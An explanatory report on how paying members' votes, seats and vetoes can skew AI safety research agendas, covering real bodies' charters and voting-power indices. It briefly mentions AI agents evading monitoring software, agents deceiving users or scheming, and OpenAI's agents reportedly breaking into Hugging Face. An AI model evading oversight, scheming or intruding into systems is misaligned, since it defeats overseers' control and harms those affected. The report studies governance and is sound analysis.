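# When funders of AI safety research vote on its priorities: conflicts of interest and their effects

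## What does it mean for a funder to have a vote on research priorities?

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause harm, whether by accident, through misuse or by acting against their operators' intentions, and how to prevent it. Some bodies that fund this research, test AI systems or write standards for them give paying members a formal say over what the body works on. Many of those members build and sell the systems under study. Their say may affect the body's research agenda, which is the questions it chooses to study or fund and how it ranks them.

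Suppose a safety research fund has a budget of $60 million a year. Four frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, pay $12 million each. Twelve smaller members, including universities, charities and an insurer, pay $1 million each. Members rank next year's topics with one vote for every million dollars they pay, so the developers hold 48 of the 60 votes. The ballot has six topics, and the fund can pay for four. One topic is how often AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, evade the software that companies use to monitor them. If they often do, regulators may require outside monitoring of every agent the developers sell, which would be expensive. All twelve smaller members rank this topic first, but all four developers rank it last, so it gets no money. The fund pays for four other topics, and competent researchers produce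 sound papers on them.

This story doesn't show that the developers behaved badly. They may have thought the topic impractical or known that their own staff were already working on it, and they do know their systems better than the other members. Someone outside the fund would see the same result whether or not they had behaved badly.

### Votes, seats and vetoes

The developers got the result they wanted through voting weight, the number or share of votes a member may cast. Voting weight applies only once somebody has drawn up the list of topics, and members can use it to move a topic they favour up the list or one they oppose down. A member's share of the votes can differ a good deal from its voting power, which is how often its votes decide the result.

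Board eligibility is the right to stand for, appoint or elect a member of the governing board, and it can influence priorities long before members vote on topics. A board may hire the director, set the budget and approve the list of candidate topics. If the developers had controlled the board of the imaginary fund, the monitoring topic might never have reached the ballot, and the twelve smaller members would have had no chance to vote on it. Outsiders would also find this harder to spot than a lost vote, which at least leaves a record that someone proposed the topic.

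A veto lets one member, or a minority acting together, block a decision. It can keep a topic off the agenda but cannot add one. Some charters grant vetoes explicitly, and others create them by requiring a large majority. If the fund needed three-quarters of its votes to approve a topic, any two developers could block one, because without their 24 votes it could get at most 36 of the 45 it needed. A veto can have an effect even when no one uses it, because staff who expect a block have little reason to spend months preparing a proposal.

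A body may group these rights into membership tiers, each with its own price. The top tier might include a board seat, and the bottom tier little more than a newsletter.

### Conflict of interest

The four developers have a conflict of interest because of their position, whether or not they did anything wrong. Under the standard definition, which comes from medicine, a conflict of interest exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary one. The US Institute of Medicine set out this definition in 2009 in the National Academies chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, drawing on work by the political theorist Dennis Thompson.

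The primary interest is the purpose the role exists to serve. In medicine it might be the welfare of patients or the integrity of research, and in the imaginary fund it is preventing harm from AI. The secondary interest is often money, but it can also be a career or a favour to a friend. It is usually legitimate, and becomes objectionable only when it outweighs the primary interest. The conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest sways anyone, and the committee that wrote the definition noted that it can sway people without their knowing.

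People who are told they have a conflict of interest often reply that they would never let money affect them, or that critics should judge the decision and ignore the finances. The National Academies chapter answers the first reply by noting that outsiders can rarely establish motives, especially an institution's, and that a serious attempt would be intrusive. Its answer to the second is that most people affected by a decision lack the knowledge to judge it, and those who have the knowledge may reach a verdict only after the damage is done. This second answer is stronger for a research agenda than for a prescription, because someone can eventually examine the outcome of a prescription, but a study that was never funded has no outcome to examine.

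The definition also explains why a vote matters more than a payment. A company that pays for research to improve its own product has an interest in the result, but nobody relies on it to choose questions for them. The health researchers Bero and Grundy (2016) argue in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* that conflicts of interest are a problem for people who make expert judgements for others. Once the company votes on the agenda of a body with a public purpose, it is making that kind of judgement for others.

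Bero and Grundy give three rules of thumb for telling a conflict of interest from the ordinary interests every expert has: someone could in principle remove the conflict, it produces bias in a consistent direction, and its influence can spread far beyond one person. A developer's vote clearly meets the first, since the developer could keep funding the research without the vote, whereas a researcher cannot simply give up their training or a long-held theory. The vote can also meet the third if the fund is large enough to shape a field. Whether it produces bias in a consistent direction is less certain. One would expect developers to vote against topics that may lead to costly rules, but a large developer might welcome a rule that hurts its smaller rivals more.

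People also disagree about whether money biases experts more than personal commitments do. In *McTear v Imperial Tobacco*, a 2005 Scottish case, the judge thought the tobacco company's well-paid experts were less biased than the plaintiff's unpaid ones, who had devoted their careers to the subject. Bero and Grundy argue that money is the greater concern, because the evidence of systematic bias is strongest for commercial sponsorship and researchers' financial ties, while personal commitments pull different people in different directions. The judge's worry is still relevant to AI safety, because the charities and academics who might vote in the developers' place often hold strong views about which risks matter.

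### Agenda bias and outcome bias

Outcome bias is a skew in the results or conclusions of studies. Lisa Bero described a case in a talk recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). Bero and a colleague had analysed reviews of the evidence on secondhand smoke, and found that those sponsored by the tobacco industry were almost 90 times more likely than others to conclude that the smoke was not harmful.

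Agenda bias is a skew in a body's choice of research questions, and it can exist even if every study is sound. Bero's example was the Center for Indoor Air Research, through which five tobacco companies funded science. Most of its projects were peer-reviewed, and none of these focused on secondhand smoke. They studied topics such as carpet fumes and whether an office plant improves the air. The center also funded some projects on secondhand smoke, but these bypassed peer review and the scientific literature and became material for court cases.

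Science has defences against outcome bias, but they are weaker than their reputation suggests. A peer reviewer can object to a conclusion that the data do not support, another laboratory can repeat the experiment, and a researcher can compare many studies by sponsor. Peer review did not prevent this bias in reviews of research on secondhand smoke. Bero found that a review's conclusion was associated only with its sponsor, not with whether it had been peer reviewed. The pattern became visible only when the reviews were compared by sponsor. Selective publication is just as hard to see in a single paper. Of 19 industry-sponsored trials of gabapentin for nerve pain, seven were never published, and investigators learned how selective the reporting had been by comparing internal company documents with the published articles.

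Even so, outcome bias leaves a study that others can check. Peer reviewers judge whether a manuscript's claims hold up, but they aren't asked why the funder did not commission a different one. Replication, too, can only repeat studies that exist. If other laboratories reran all four of the imaginary fund's projects and confirmed every result, nobody would know any more about agents that evade monitoring.

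Detecting agenda bias requires comparing what a body studied with what it could have studied. The comparison needs an outside standard, such as a list of priorities from people with no stake in the answer or the portfolio of a funder with different interests, and any such standard can be disputed. Every budget leaves most questions unfunded, so an omission is evidence of bias only if the funders' interests explain it better than cost, difficulty or lack of promise does.

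The two biases can be hard to distinguish in how a study frames its question. Bero and Grundy list this framing among the ways that money can influence results even when the methods are rigorous. The imaginary fund might agree to study monitoring after all, but ask only whether agents evade it during five-minute tasks. The answer could be correct but of little use for agents that work all day.

Sociologists of science call research "undone science" when part of the public wants it but it never happens because nobody with money wants to pay for it. A single fund's agenda can be biased without leaving such a gap in the field, for example if a government agency takes up the monitoring topic a year after the fund drops it. How much harm a skewed vote can do therefore depends on who else is funding research.

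### Who pays for AI safety research

Companies, philanthropies and governments all fund AI safety research, and philanthropic spending is the easiest to count. Companies spend much of their share internally. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), most of the company's work towards its public mission, including safety research, takes place in-house because it has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value". No reliable public figure exists for what frontier developers spend on internal safety research, so any ranking of the three sources by size is a guess.

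The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety* by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that discloses Coefficient as its own main funder. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), by Coefficient managing director Luke Muehlhauser, gives a similar figure for 2026. That sum covers all of Coefficient's AI grants, including those for new organisations and policy work, so the amount for research alone is smaller.

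Other established donors work on a different scale. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (July 2026) puts the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic at up to $100 million in 2026 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, at around $30–40 million in a typical recent year. A newcomer, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, owns a large stake in OpenAI and intends to spend at least $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. OpenAI says the foundation's AI safety funding will support independent testing, stronger industry standards and foundational research.

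Government money is harder to total, partly because some of it pays for the governments' own institutes. *A genealogy of AI safety*, also from July 2026, lists $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), $74 million for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, $36.5 million from Canada, and about $20 million each from the US National Science Foundation and Australia. These add up to roughly $309 million over several years, less than Coefficient gave in 2025 alone.

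The Alignment Project, a fund UK AISI launched in 2025, raised £27 million from governments, philanthropies and companies. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and names Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the other backers. UK AISI shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications, expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants. Developers can evidently contribute to a fund that leaves the assessment of projects to experts. The programme has closed to applications, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar one in 2026 as unlikely.

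The mix may soon change, because more philanthropic money is coming from the AI industry. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The pledge is for charitable causes of every kind, and nobody knows how much will go to safety research.

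In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) argues that independent scrutiny of frontier developers is coming to depend on those developers' share prices. One of the article's examples is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. OpenAI brought Redwood in to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Coefficient's money now comes mostly from an older fortune, so the argument applies better to the next wave of donors. A donor whose wealth is in AI shares has a financial interest in how the research turns out, even if the gift carries no vote.

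Companies can always decline to pay for research they dislike. The question is whether giving paying members a formal vote changes which safety questions get studied more than their money alone would, and whether any skew outweighs the benefits of the vote. It may bring in contributions that companies would not otherwise make and knowledge that only developers have. The charters of existing bodies set out paying members' rights, and researchers can use the mathematics of voting to measure how much control those rights give. Health research and standard-setting offer decades of experience with industry sponsors and members who buy influence. The evidence from AI safety is more recent but bears most directly on the question.

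## What can paying members decide in AI safety and testing bodies today?

As of December 2026, no AI safety research body appears to publish a rule like the imaginary fund's, which gives members more votes for paying more. Some bodies reserve votes or seats for certain classes of member, and others let companies pay to help define research projects. Companies also give to pooled funds. These funds publish no voting rights for donors, but they don't always disclose who picks the topics.

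### The AI Verify Foundation

The AI Verify Foundation in Singapore, which develops open-source tools for testing AI systems, is the clearest case of companies voting on a safety agenda. Organisations join as Premier or General Members, and only Premier Members can vote. Singapore's Infocommunications Media Development Authority, a government agency, collected statements of support in *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*. Google contributed one, so at least one frontier developer has had a vote on tools that could test its own products.

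Under the AI Verify Foundation's membership charter, each Premier Member appoints one representative to a governing committee. The representatives elect a chair, who can add non-voting members to the committee. The committee aims for consensus. If it has to vote, each representative has one vote and the chair breaks ties. At least two-thirds of the representatives must attend a meeting for it to make decisions, which then need a simple majority. With nine Premier Members, for example, six would have to attend, and four of them could carry a decision. Four members could also block a decision at a meeting by staying away, although the other five could respond with an electronic vote, which requires a majority of the whole committee.

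The committee's most important task concerns the product roadmap, the plan for which testing tools the foundation will develop. The charter describes this task as "providing guidance on the development and setting the direction of" the roadmap, which could mean that the committee sets the direction or only that it advises whoever does. Another clause supports the first reading, because it makes the committee responsible for voting on any roadmap matters that come before it. But the charter doesn't specify who decides which matters those are, and whoever does can keep a topic from being voted on.

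A roadmap for testing tools can be skewed much like a research agenda. Suppose the committee approved tests for biased hiring software and put off tests for AI agents that deceive their users. Companies could soon show how their hiring software scored on bias, but most would have no easy way to check their agents for deception. Even if every test in the toolkit were accurate, the gap would benefit a company whose agents sometimes deceive people.

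General Members have no seat on the committee, though they can contribute code, as can people outside the foundation. They cannot vote to expand their own role, because amending the charter requires approval from two-thirds of the Premier Members' representatives. The committee will also decide who sits on a future technical committee and what it does.

However, Premier Members do not own the foundation, which is a wholly owned subsidiary of IMDA, according to AI Verify Foundation's *About the Foundation*. Under a footnote to the charter, Premier and General Members are not members in company law and have none of the rights that Singapore's Companies Act gives to such members. They have a contract instead. As the owner, IMDA can presumably overrule them, but the charter doesn't mention IMDA or include a procedure for handling disagreements. Premier Members control the roadmap if IMDA always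 follows the committee's votes, but they have little power over it if IMDA treats those votes as advice.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which is closer to the truth, because the committee's proceedings are confidential unless it decides otherwise. If the committee voted down a topic, there would by default be no public record of it. The cost of a vote is also unclear, because the charter lists no fee for either kind of membership.

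### The Coalition for Secure AI

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) publishes its prices and voting rules. It develops guidance and tools for protecting AI systems from attacks, such as model theft or tampering with training data. OASIS, which develops technical standards, hosts the coalition. CoSAI's founding premier sponsors were Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal (OASIS, 2024).

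According to CoSAI's *Join Us*, each organisation that joins gets one vote on the governing board, whatever it pays. The page lists annual dues of $70,000 for premier sponsors, $2,600 to $31,500 for other companies (depending on how many people they employ), and $1,300 for universities, nonprofit trade associations and some government agencies. OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2022), which bind CoSAI, also let every sponsor appoint one voting board member.

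CoSAI's board chooses committee members, approves the technologies that CoSAI will support and decides which work to put forward as a formal standard. People who pay nothing can contribute code and comments, but they can join the board only as expert representatives, one from each technical steering committee, each with a vote. The board creates these committees and decides how to select their members, so sponsors have some influence over the experts' votes too.

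Sponsors cannot widen CoSAI's scope, though. Its founding charter (CoSAI, 2024) excludes misinformation, bias, hateful content, phishing, malware generation and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). There is an innocent explanation for these exclusions, since protecting a model from thieves takes different skills from stopping it producing harmful text, and the drafters wanted to avoid duplicating other groups' work.

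But under OASIS's rules, the board can amend the binding scope only to remove an ambiguity or narrow the scope. The founders therefore set the outer limit of CoSAI's standards before any later sponsor had a vote. Each organisation has one vote, but only on what the founders left open. A sponsor who joined tomorrow and wanted a standard for measuring hallucinations would have to take the idea elsewhere, even if every other board member agreed.

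A minority can also block some decisions. Changing the scope and giving final approval to a specification, CoSAI's most formal kind of document, both require a special majority. OASIS's *Special Majority* defines this for technical committees as at least two-thirds of the voting members voting yes and no more than a quarter voting no. If the same definition applies to CoSAI's board, eleven members of a board of 40 could defeat a specification that the other 29 supported. Outsiders could at least find out, because OASIS requires its projects to keep their discussions and decisions in public archives and to post a note of what each meeting decided.

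### Seats with a price

The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, supports open-source software for AI agents. It is not a safety body, but it publishes a clear price for board seats. It charges platinum members $350,000, and each gets a guaranteed seat on the governing board. It allows only eight platinum members and currently lists the tier as unavailable.

Gold members each pay $200,000 and can nominate someone for a board seat that they share and fill by election. A platinum member pays less than twice as much and gets its own seat. Silver members pay between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on their size, and can nominate people to committees but have no board seat. These prices are for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation, and others pay up to $20,000 more. Nonprofits, universities and government bodies can join for free as associates, but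 they have no votes or board representation.

In April 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation advertised in *Members* that its Platinum members had influence over its strategy, budget and approval of new technical projects, and full voting rights on important decisions. Its current list of benefits offers them "direct input" on strategy, new projects and policy. A safety research body with the same structure would reserve board seats for its eight richest members, while academics with no product to sell could observe but not vote. At CoSAI, by contrast, a university can buy an equal vote for $1,300.

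The AI Alliance, a network of organisations that work on open-source AI, also reserves seats on its programme steering committee for its top tier. Its charitable arm charges nothing but expects members to contribute staff time or other resources to at least one project. Its trade association charges companies between $1,250 and $75,000 a year. The $75,000 tier comes with a committee seat, and companies can join it only by invitation. A large company that pays $50,000 gets no seat but can take part in every work group and read research early.

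Members in the top tier can also lead a work group and comment on research before the alliance releases it. Early comments can correct mistakes, but they can also soften conclusions a company dislikes. The list of benefits includes no right to edit or block a publication. It also omits how the steering committee votes and what happens when the committee and a work group disagree, so the value of a seat is hard to judge from outside.

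### Access without a vote

Stanford University's Center for AI Safety sells involvement in its research, though not votes. According to its *Executive Overview* (2026), which the center wrote for prospective corporate partners, a supporter pays $50,000 a year and gets no "research theme engagement", an associate pays $150,000 and gets one theme, and a strategic member pays $300,000 and gets two. Above the lowest tier, the price is therefore $150,000 a theme. Among AI safety research bodies with published terms, this is the closest to the imaginary fund's one vote for every million dollars.

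According to the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Industry Affiliates Program*, member companies will have "direct influence on research direction". Strategic members work with faculty to define flagship projects about the safety problems that matter most to their companies. Any member can ask for additional funding to go to a particular research area or a named professor, but the programme director decides the allocation. Members in the upper two tiers can also send a visiting scholar for another $75,000.

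Companies had a more formal role under the program's earlier terms. The Stanford Center for AI Safety then offered "core" members, who also paid $300,000 a year, a seat on its board of advisors and opportunities to "help define the research agenda". The current list of benefits does not include a board seat. The earlier terms also cited university policies on openness and faculty members' freedom to choose their own topics and methods. The center still refers companies to Stanford's rules for such programs.

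Those policies protect against outcome bias better than against agenda bias. The center shares the results of member-funded research with the public, so a company cannot keep an awkward finding to itself. Professors can also refuse projects, but they and graduate students have limited time, and sponsored projects are easier to start than unsponsored ones. If enough of them reasonably choose sponsored projects, the center's research will drift towards its members' problems even without a vote.

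The drift doesn't necessarily favour frontier developers. The center's listed corporate members are the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, the consultancy Accenture, and NRI. A truck company's most urgent safety questions may be ones the public also wants answered.

Companies have less control in the consortium run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that specialises in measurement. The consortium started in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, universities and civil society groups. VentureBeat reported at the time that each member paid a flat $1,000 a year, a fee low enough to give rich members no obvious advantage. But members also contribute expertise, data and AI models, and a frontier developer has more to offer there than a small charity.

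NIST controls the group's agenda. In May 2026 it renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and announced that the consortium would continue some of its previous work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American AI. The announcement mentioned no vote by the more than 280 organisations in the original consortium. Existing members had to sign an amendment to their agreements. FedScoop described the change as part of a shift in the government's approach to AI under President Trump.

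The six new task groups still include safety work. One restarts earlier work on chemical and biological security, and another will look for gaps in the science of evaluating AI, using suggestions from many kinds of organisation. Members can influence priorities through the second group, but only by persuasion.

By October 2026, NIST had changed its invitation to new members again. It now describes the consortium's purpose as a science of measurement "to promote the development of super intelligence", and warns that the consortium's activities may change with the government's priorities. Taking votes away from companies gives control of the agenda to whoever runs the government, who may also want fewer studies of some risks than the public does.

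The consortium's present terms are only partly public. NIST lists no fee on its web pages for applicants, and it shows its membership agreement template only to applicants who qualify. Only members receive the full list of activities. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members must use fixed wording to describe the consortium in public and must send any planned opinion article to NIST for clearance. These rules would make it hard for a member to write in a newspaper that the consortium was neglecting an important risk.

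### Pooled funds

Donors to a pooled fund often hold no membership, so any influence they have depends on who runs the fund. The AI Safety Fund, for example, began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from several philanthropies and from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founders of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. At first an outside organisation, Meridian Prime, administered the fund independently, according to an earlier version of the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. The Meridian Institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly ever since, according to the current version of the page.

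The Frontier Model Forum, which the four companies founded, now runs the AI Safety Fund, which they helped pay for. In December 2025 the fund awarded more than $5 million to 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* cites a "rigorous review process" but doesn't name the reviewers or the people who made the final choice. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address "urgent bottlenecks", and presumably it decides what counts as urgent. It has not disclosed whether its member companies vote on topics or approve grants, or whether the philanthropic donors have any say.

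The December grants are weak evidence about how the Forum will use this control, because their topics date from before the change. The calls for proposals went out in late 2024, while Meridian still ran the fund, and covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents.

One of the grants is also hard to explain as simple self-protection. It pays Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, meaning the covert pursuit of aims that their operators did not choose. That is close to the topic that the developers voted down in the imaginary fund. But developers can use a better monitor, whereas a study of how often agents get past existing monitors could bring them new regulation.

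The UK government still runs the Alignment Project. None of the project's corporate backers, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, is publicly known to have a vote. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Amazon Web Services and Anthropic would contribute computing resources. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the institute decides whether a proposal falls within the fund's scope when this is unclear.

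OpenAI denies having any influence over the choice of projects. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's money lets the fund support more proposals that have already passed review. The timing supports this, at least for the first round, because a donor who joins after experts have reviewed the proposals cannot change what researchers applied to study. Whether funders will influence later rounds is less certain. UK AISI says that "the coalition of funders may consider higher value projects in the future", but does not explain what part the funders would play.

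Influence could also come through the fund's advisers. The UK AI Security Institute lists seven, one still to be confirmed, who "guide the direction and research focus" of the project. One is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who sat on OpenAI's board when the project launched in 2025, before OpenAI became a backer. Another is the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whose nonprofit LawZero won a grant from the fund for a project he leads.

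*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) examined how the government handled Bengio's two roles. In October 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what part the advisers play in funding decisions, what interests they had declared, and what rules determined when an adviser must stay out of a decision (recusal). The government answered that LawZero's grant was worth up to £697,756 over 21 months, and that the advisory board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". It did not answer the questions about declared interests and recusal.

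Keeping advisers out of decisions on individual grants protects the choice between applications, but it does less to protect the research agenda, because advisers can still help decide what research the fund calls for. Kahl notes that UK AISI published its first call for proposals on the day it announced the board, so the advisers could have shaped that call only if UK AISI had consulted them beforehand. Nobody has said publicly whether it did. Kahl treats these as questions for the institution and makes no allegation against Bengio.

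Two backers of the Alignment Project, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and Anthropic, have a similar overlap. A 2026 letter on the UK Parliament website questioned the government's decision to let Matt Clifford remain the agency's chair while taking a senior job at Anthropic. It asked what assessment of conflicts of interest had preceded the decision, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal. The letter concerned the agency's independence, not the Alignment Project, but the case shows how a company can become connected to a public funder without buying a vote.

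### The rules side by side

CoSAI and the AI Verify Foundation give each eligible member one vote. The Agentic AI Foundation and the AI Alliance link seats to the fee a member pays, so who may vote depends on payment, though the weight of each vote may not. Stanford and NIST offer access and participation, and the two pooled funds publish no rights for donors. The prices below are annual where the body specifies a period.

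| Body | Who pays | How much | What the payment buys | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify Foundation | Premier and General Members | No fee in the charter | Premier: one committee vote each. General: no vote | IMDA, as owner |
| CoSAI | Companies, universities, trade associations, public agencies | $1,300 to $70,000 a year | One board vote each | OASIS, on matters of procedure |
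| Agentic AI Foundation (not a safety body) | Mainly companies | $5,000 to $350,000, free for associates | Platinum: a board seat. Gold: a share in an elected seat. Silver and associates: no board seat | Not stated in the price list |
| AI Alliance (trade association) | Companies | $1,250 to $75,000 a year | Top tier: a steering committee seat. Others: work groups and early access to research | Not stated in the price list |
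| Stanford Center for AI Safety | Companies | $50,000 to $300,000 a year | Involvement in up to two research themes, no vote | Programme director, on extra funding; faculty, on their own topics |
| NIST AI Consortium | Companies, universities, nonprofits and others | $1,000 a year in 2024, no current fee published | Participation, no published vote | NIST |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropies | Over $10 million in total | No published rights | The Forum, through people it has not named |
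| UK AISI's Alignment Project | Governments, companies, philanthropies and investors | Over £27 million in total, including £5.6 million from OpenAI | No published vote | UK AISI |

Gaps in the public record matter most where a company's influence would be hardest to detect. Anyone who suspects that CoSAI's sponsors suppressed a topic can search its archives for the proposal. Checking is harder at the AI Verify Foundation, where meetings are confidential, and at the AI Safety Fund, where the public record doesn't even show whom to ask.

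## How much control do votes, seats and vetoes give?

A member's share of the votes is a poor guide to how often that member can change a result. In *Voting Power*, Napel (2017) gives the example of a council that decides by simple majority and whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes. Any two members have a majority and no single member does, so all three have the same power, although the first has more than three times as many votes as the third.

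This council uses weighted voting. Members can have different voting weights, and a motion passes when the weights in favour reach a fixed total, called the quota. One vote per member is the special case where all the weights are equal.

A member can have a vote that never affects the result. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) cites Luxembourg, which from 1958 to 1972 had no influence over votes in the council of what is now the European Union. A proposal needed 12 votes to pass. Luxembourg had one vote, and the other five countries had either four or two each. Any combination of those five had an even number of votes, so they could never total exactly 11, the only number at which Luxembourg's vote would have changed the result.

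### The Banzhaf index

The Banzhaf index measures a member's voting power by counting the cases in which its vote changes the result. A coalition is any set of members who vote in favour, whether or not they agreed to act together. A member's vote is decisive when it turns a losing coalition into a winning one, and the member's index is its share of all members' decisive votes. Lionel Penrose proposed the approach in 1946, but it became popular only after John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965.

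Suppose a research fund has three large payers with 4 votes each and four small payers with 1 vote each. The quota is 9 of the 16 votes. From the point of view of one large payer, the other six members can divide between yes and no in 64 ways. Its 4 votes are decisive when the others have between 5 and 8 votes in favour, which happens in 31 of the 64:

- One of the other two large payers is in favour, along with at least one small payer (2 × 15 = 30 cases).
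- Both of the other large payers are in favour, and no small payer is (1 case).

A small payer is decisive only when the others cast exactly 8 votes in favour. That requires two large payers to vote in favour and the other three small payers to vote against, and there are only 3 ways to pick the two large payers.

The three large payers are therefore decisive in 93 cases and the four small payers in 12. The large payers hold 75% of the votes but about 89% of the power (93 of 105 cases). If two large payers oppose a topic, the small payers can't pass it even with the third large payer's help, because together they have only 8 votes.

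Napel also gives a formula for how often members get the result they voted for. If every member is equally likely to vote yes or no, this probability is one half plus half the member's chance of being decisive. That is about 74% for a large payer and 52% for a small one. An outsider with no vote would agree with the result half the time, so having a vote raises the small payer's rate by only about two percentage points.

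The main alternative is the Shapley–Shubik index. Members join a motion's supporters one at a time, and the member whose votes first bring the total to the quota is pivotal. A member's index is the share of all possible joining orders in which that member is pivotal. In the seven-member fund, the two indices agree exactly. Each large payer is pivotal in 1,488 of the 5,040 orders and each small payer in 144, which again gives the large payers together about 89% of the power.

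Power indices can also disagree sharply. Petróczy considers a member with 20% of the votes when 200 small members share the rest equally and half the votes are enough to win. The large member has about 98% of the power on the Banzhaf index but only 25% on the Shapley–Shubik index. The Banzhaf figure is high because 200 members who vote independently will nearly always split almost evenly, so the large member decides the outcome. If the 200 were universities that mostly agreed with one another, they would often outvote it.

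As a rough guide, Napel recommends the Banzhaf index when members vote yes or no on proposals made without regard to their preferences, and the Shapley–Shubik index when members shape the proposals themselves and their preferences lie along a spectrum. A fund might fit either description, depending on who writes its list of topics.

### What a veto adds

If the seven-member fund raised its quota to 13, each large payer could block any topic alone, because the other members together have only 12 votes. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting Rule*, argues for measuring this kind of power separately, as the sociologist James Coleman proposed. A member's power to prevent action is the share of winning coalitions that would lose without its vote. Its power to initiate action is the share of losing coalitions that would win if it joined.

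| In the seven-member fund | Quota of 9 | Quota of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all possible coalitions that win | 48% | 12% |
| Large payer's power to prevent action | 51% | 100% |
| Large payer's power to initiate action | 46% | 13% |
| Small payer's power to prevent action | 5% | 7% |
| Small payer's power to initiate action | 4% | 1% |

The higher quota suits a company that mainly wants to keep one or two topics off the agenda, but is bad for one that wants the fund to get research done. The four small payers can also now block a topic by all voting against it, even when all three large payers want it.

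The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, also gives its members votes largely according to how much money they contribute. Petróczy finds that the United States has 16.49% of the votes on the IMF's Board of Governors and 23.26% of the Banzhaf power when a decision needs half the votes. Some important decisions need 85%, and for those its share of the power falls to 2.90%, the same as Japan's, China's or Germany's. Yet the United States has a veto that the Banzhaf shares don't show. It is the only member that can block those decisions alone, because the others have less than 84% of the votes between them.

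Leech argues in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund* that the 85% rule, which gives the United States its veto, also limits the country's power to get its own policies accepted, and that it would have more influence if simple majorities decided everything. A frontier developer with a veto over safety research might accept a similar limit if it cared more about stopping a few studies than about starting new ones.

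### When members want the same thing

The Banzhaf index treats all coalitions as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that each member votes yes or no with equal probability and independently of the others. It also leaves out bargaining. Leech defends the assumption of random voting as a way to measure what the rules allow, not to describe how people behave. Napel warns that the index may be little help in predicting a particular vote.

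Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the random-voting assumption against American and European elections and rejected it. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment in which people could trade votes in online chat rooms, and found that the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices did reflect their power. The two findings are compatible because the experimenters had tried to remove every political force except vote trading. Bargaining may therefore reduce the indices' accuracy less than shared interests do.

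Shared interests matter a great deal in the imaginary fund from the start of this report, where four developers have 12 votes each and twelve smaller members have 1 each. If that fund decided each topic by a simple majority, 31 of its 60 votes, the developers would have 80% of the votes but only about 60% of the Banzhaf power, because the smaller members could often settle the result when the developers split two against two. But the developers voted together on the monitoring topic, and under majority rule their 48 votes would leave the smaller members with no power. The 60% is an average over every possible division of votes, and most of those divisions are unlikely on a topic that threatens all four developers.

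A topic that threatens every developer on a body loses even when their votes are equal. If nine paying developers have one vote each, each has one-ninth of the power, and the body scores as perfectly fair on the index. But the index measures only how members share power among themselves, and the people whom AI might harm are not members. This is one reason some standard-setting bodies have balance rules, which limit how much of a committee may come from one kind of interest.

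A group with fewer than half the votes can also dominate if the other voters are divided. Suppose four of the nine members are developers who always vote together, and five votes are enough to win. The developers need only one ally to pass or block a topic. If the other five members vote independently and at random, the developers get their way in 31 of 32 cases, losing only when all five vote against them.

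International lending offers some evidence that contributors can steer money towards their allies when votes are tied to contributions. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has about 41% of the votes at the IMF. Druschke and Nievas (2026) find in *The Global Democratic Deficit* that 67% of IMF lending goes to countries that are closely aligned with the G7 but have only 6% of the developing world's population. At the United Nations, which ties votes less tightly to contributions, about 20% of the money goes to countries aligned with the permanent members of the Security Council.

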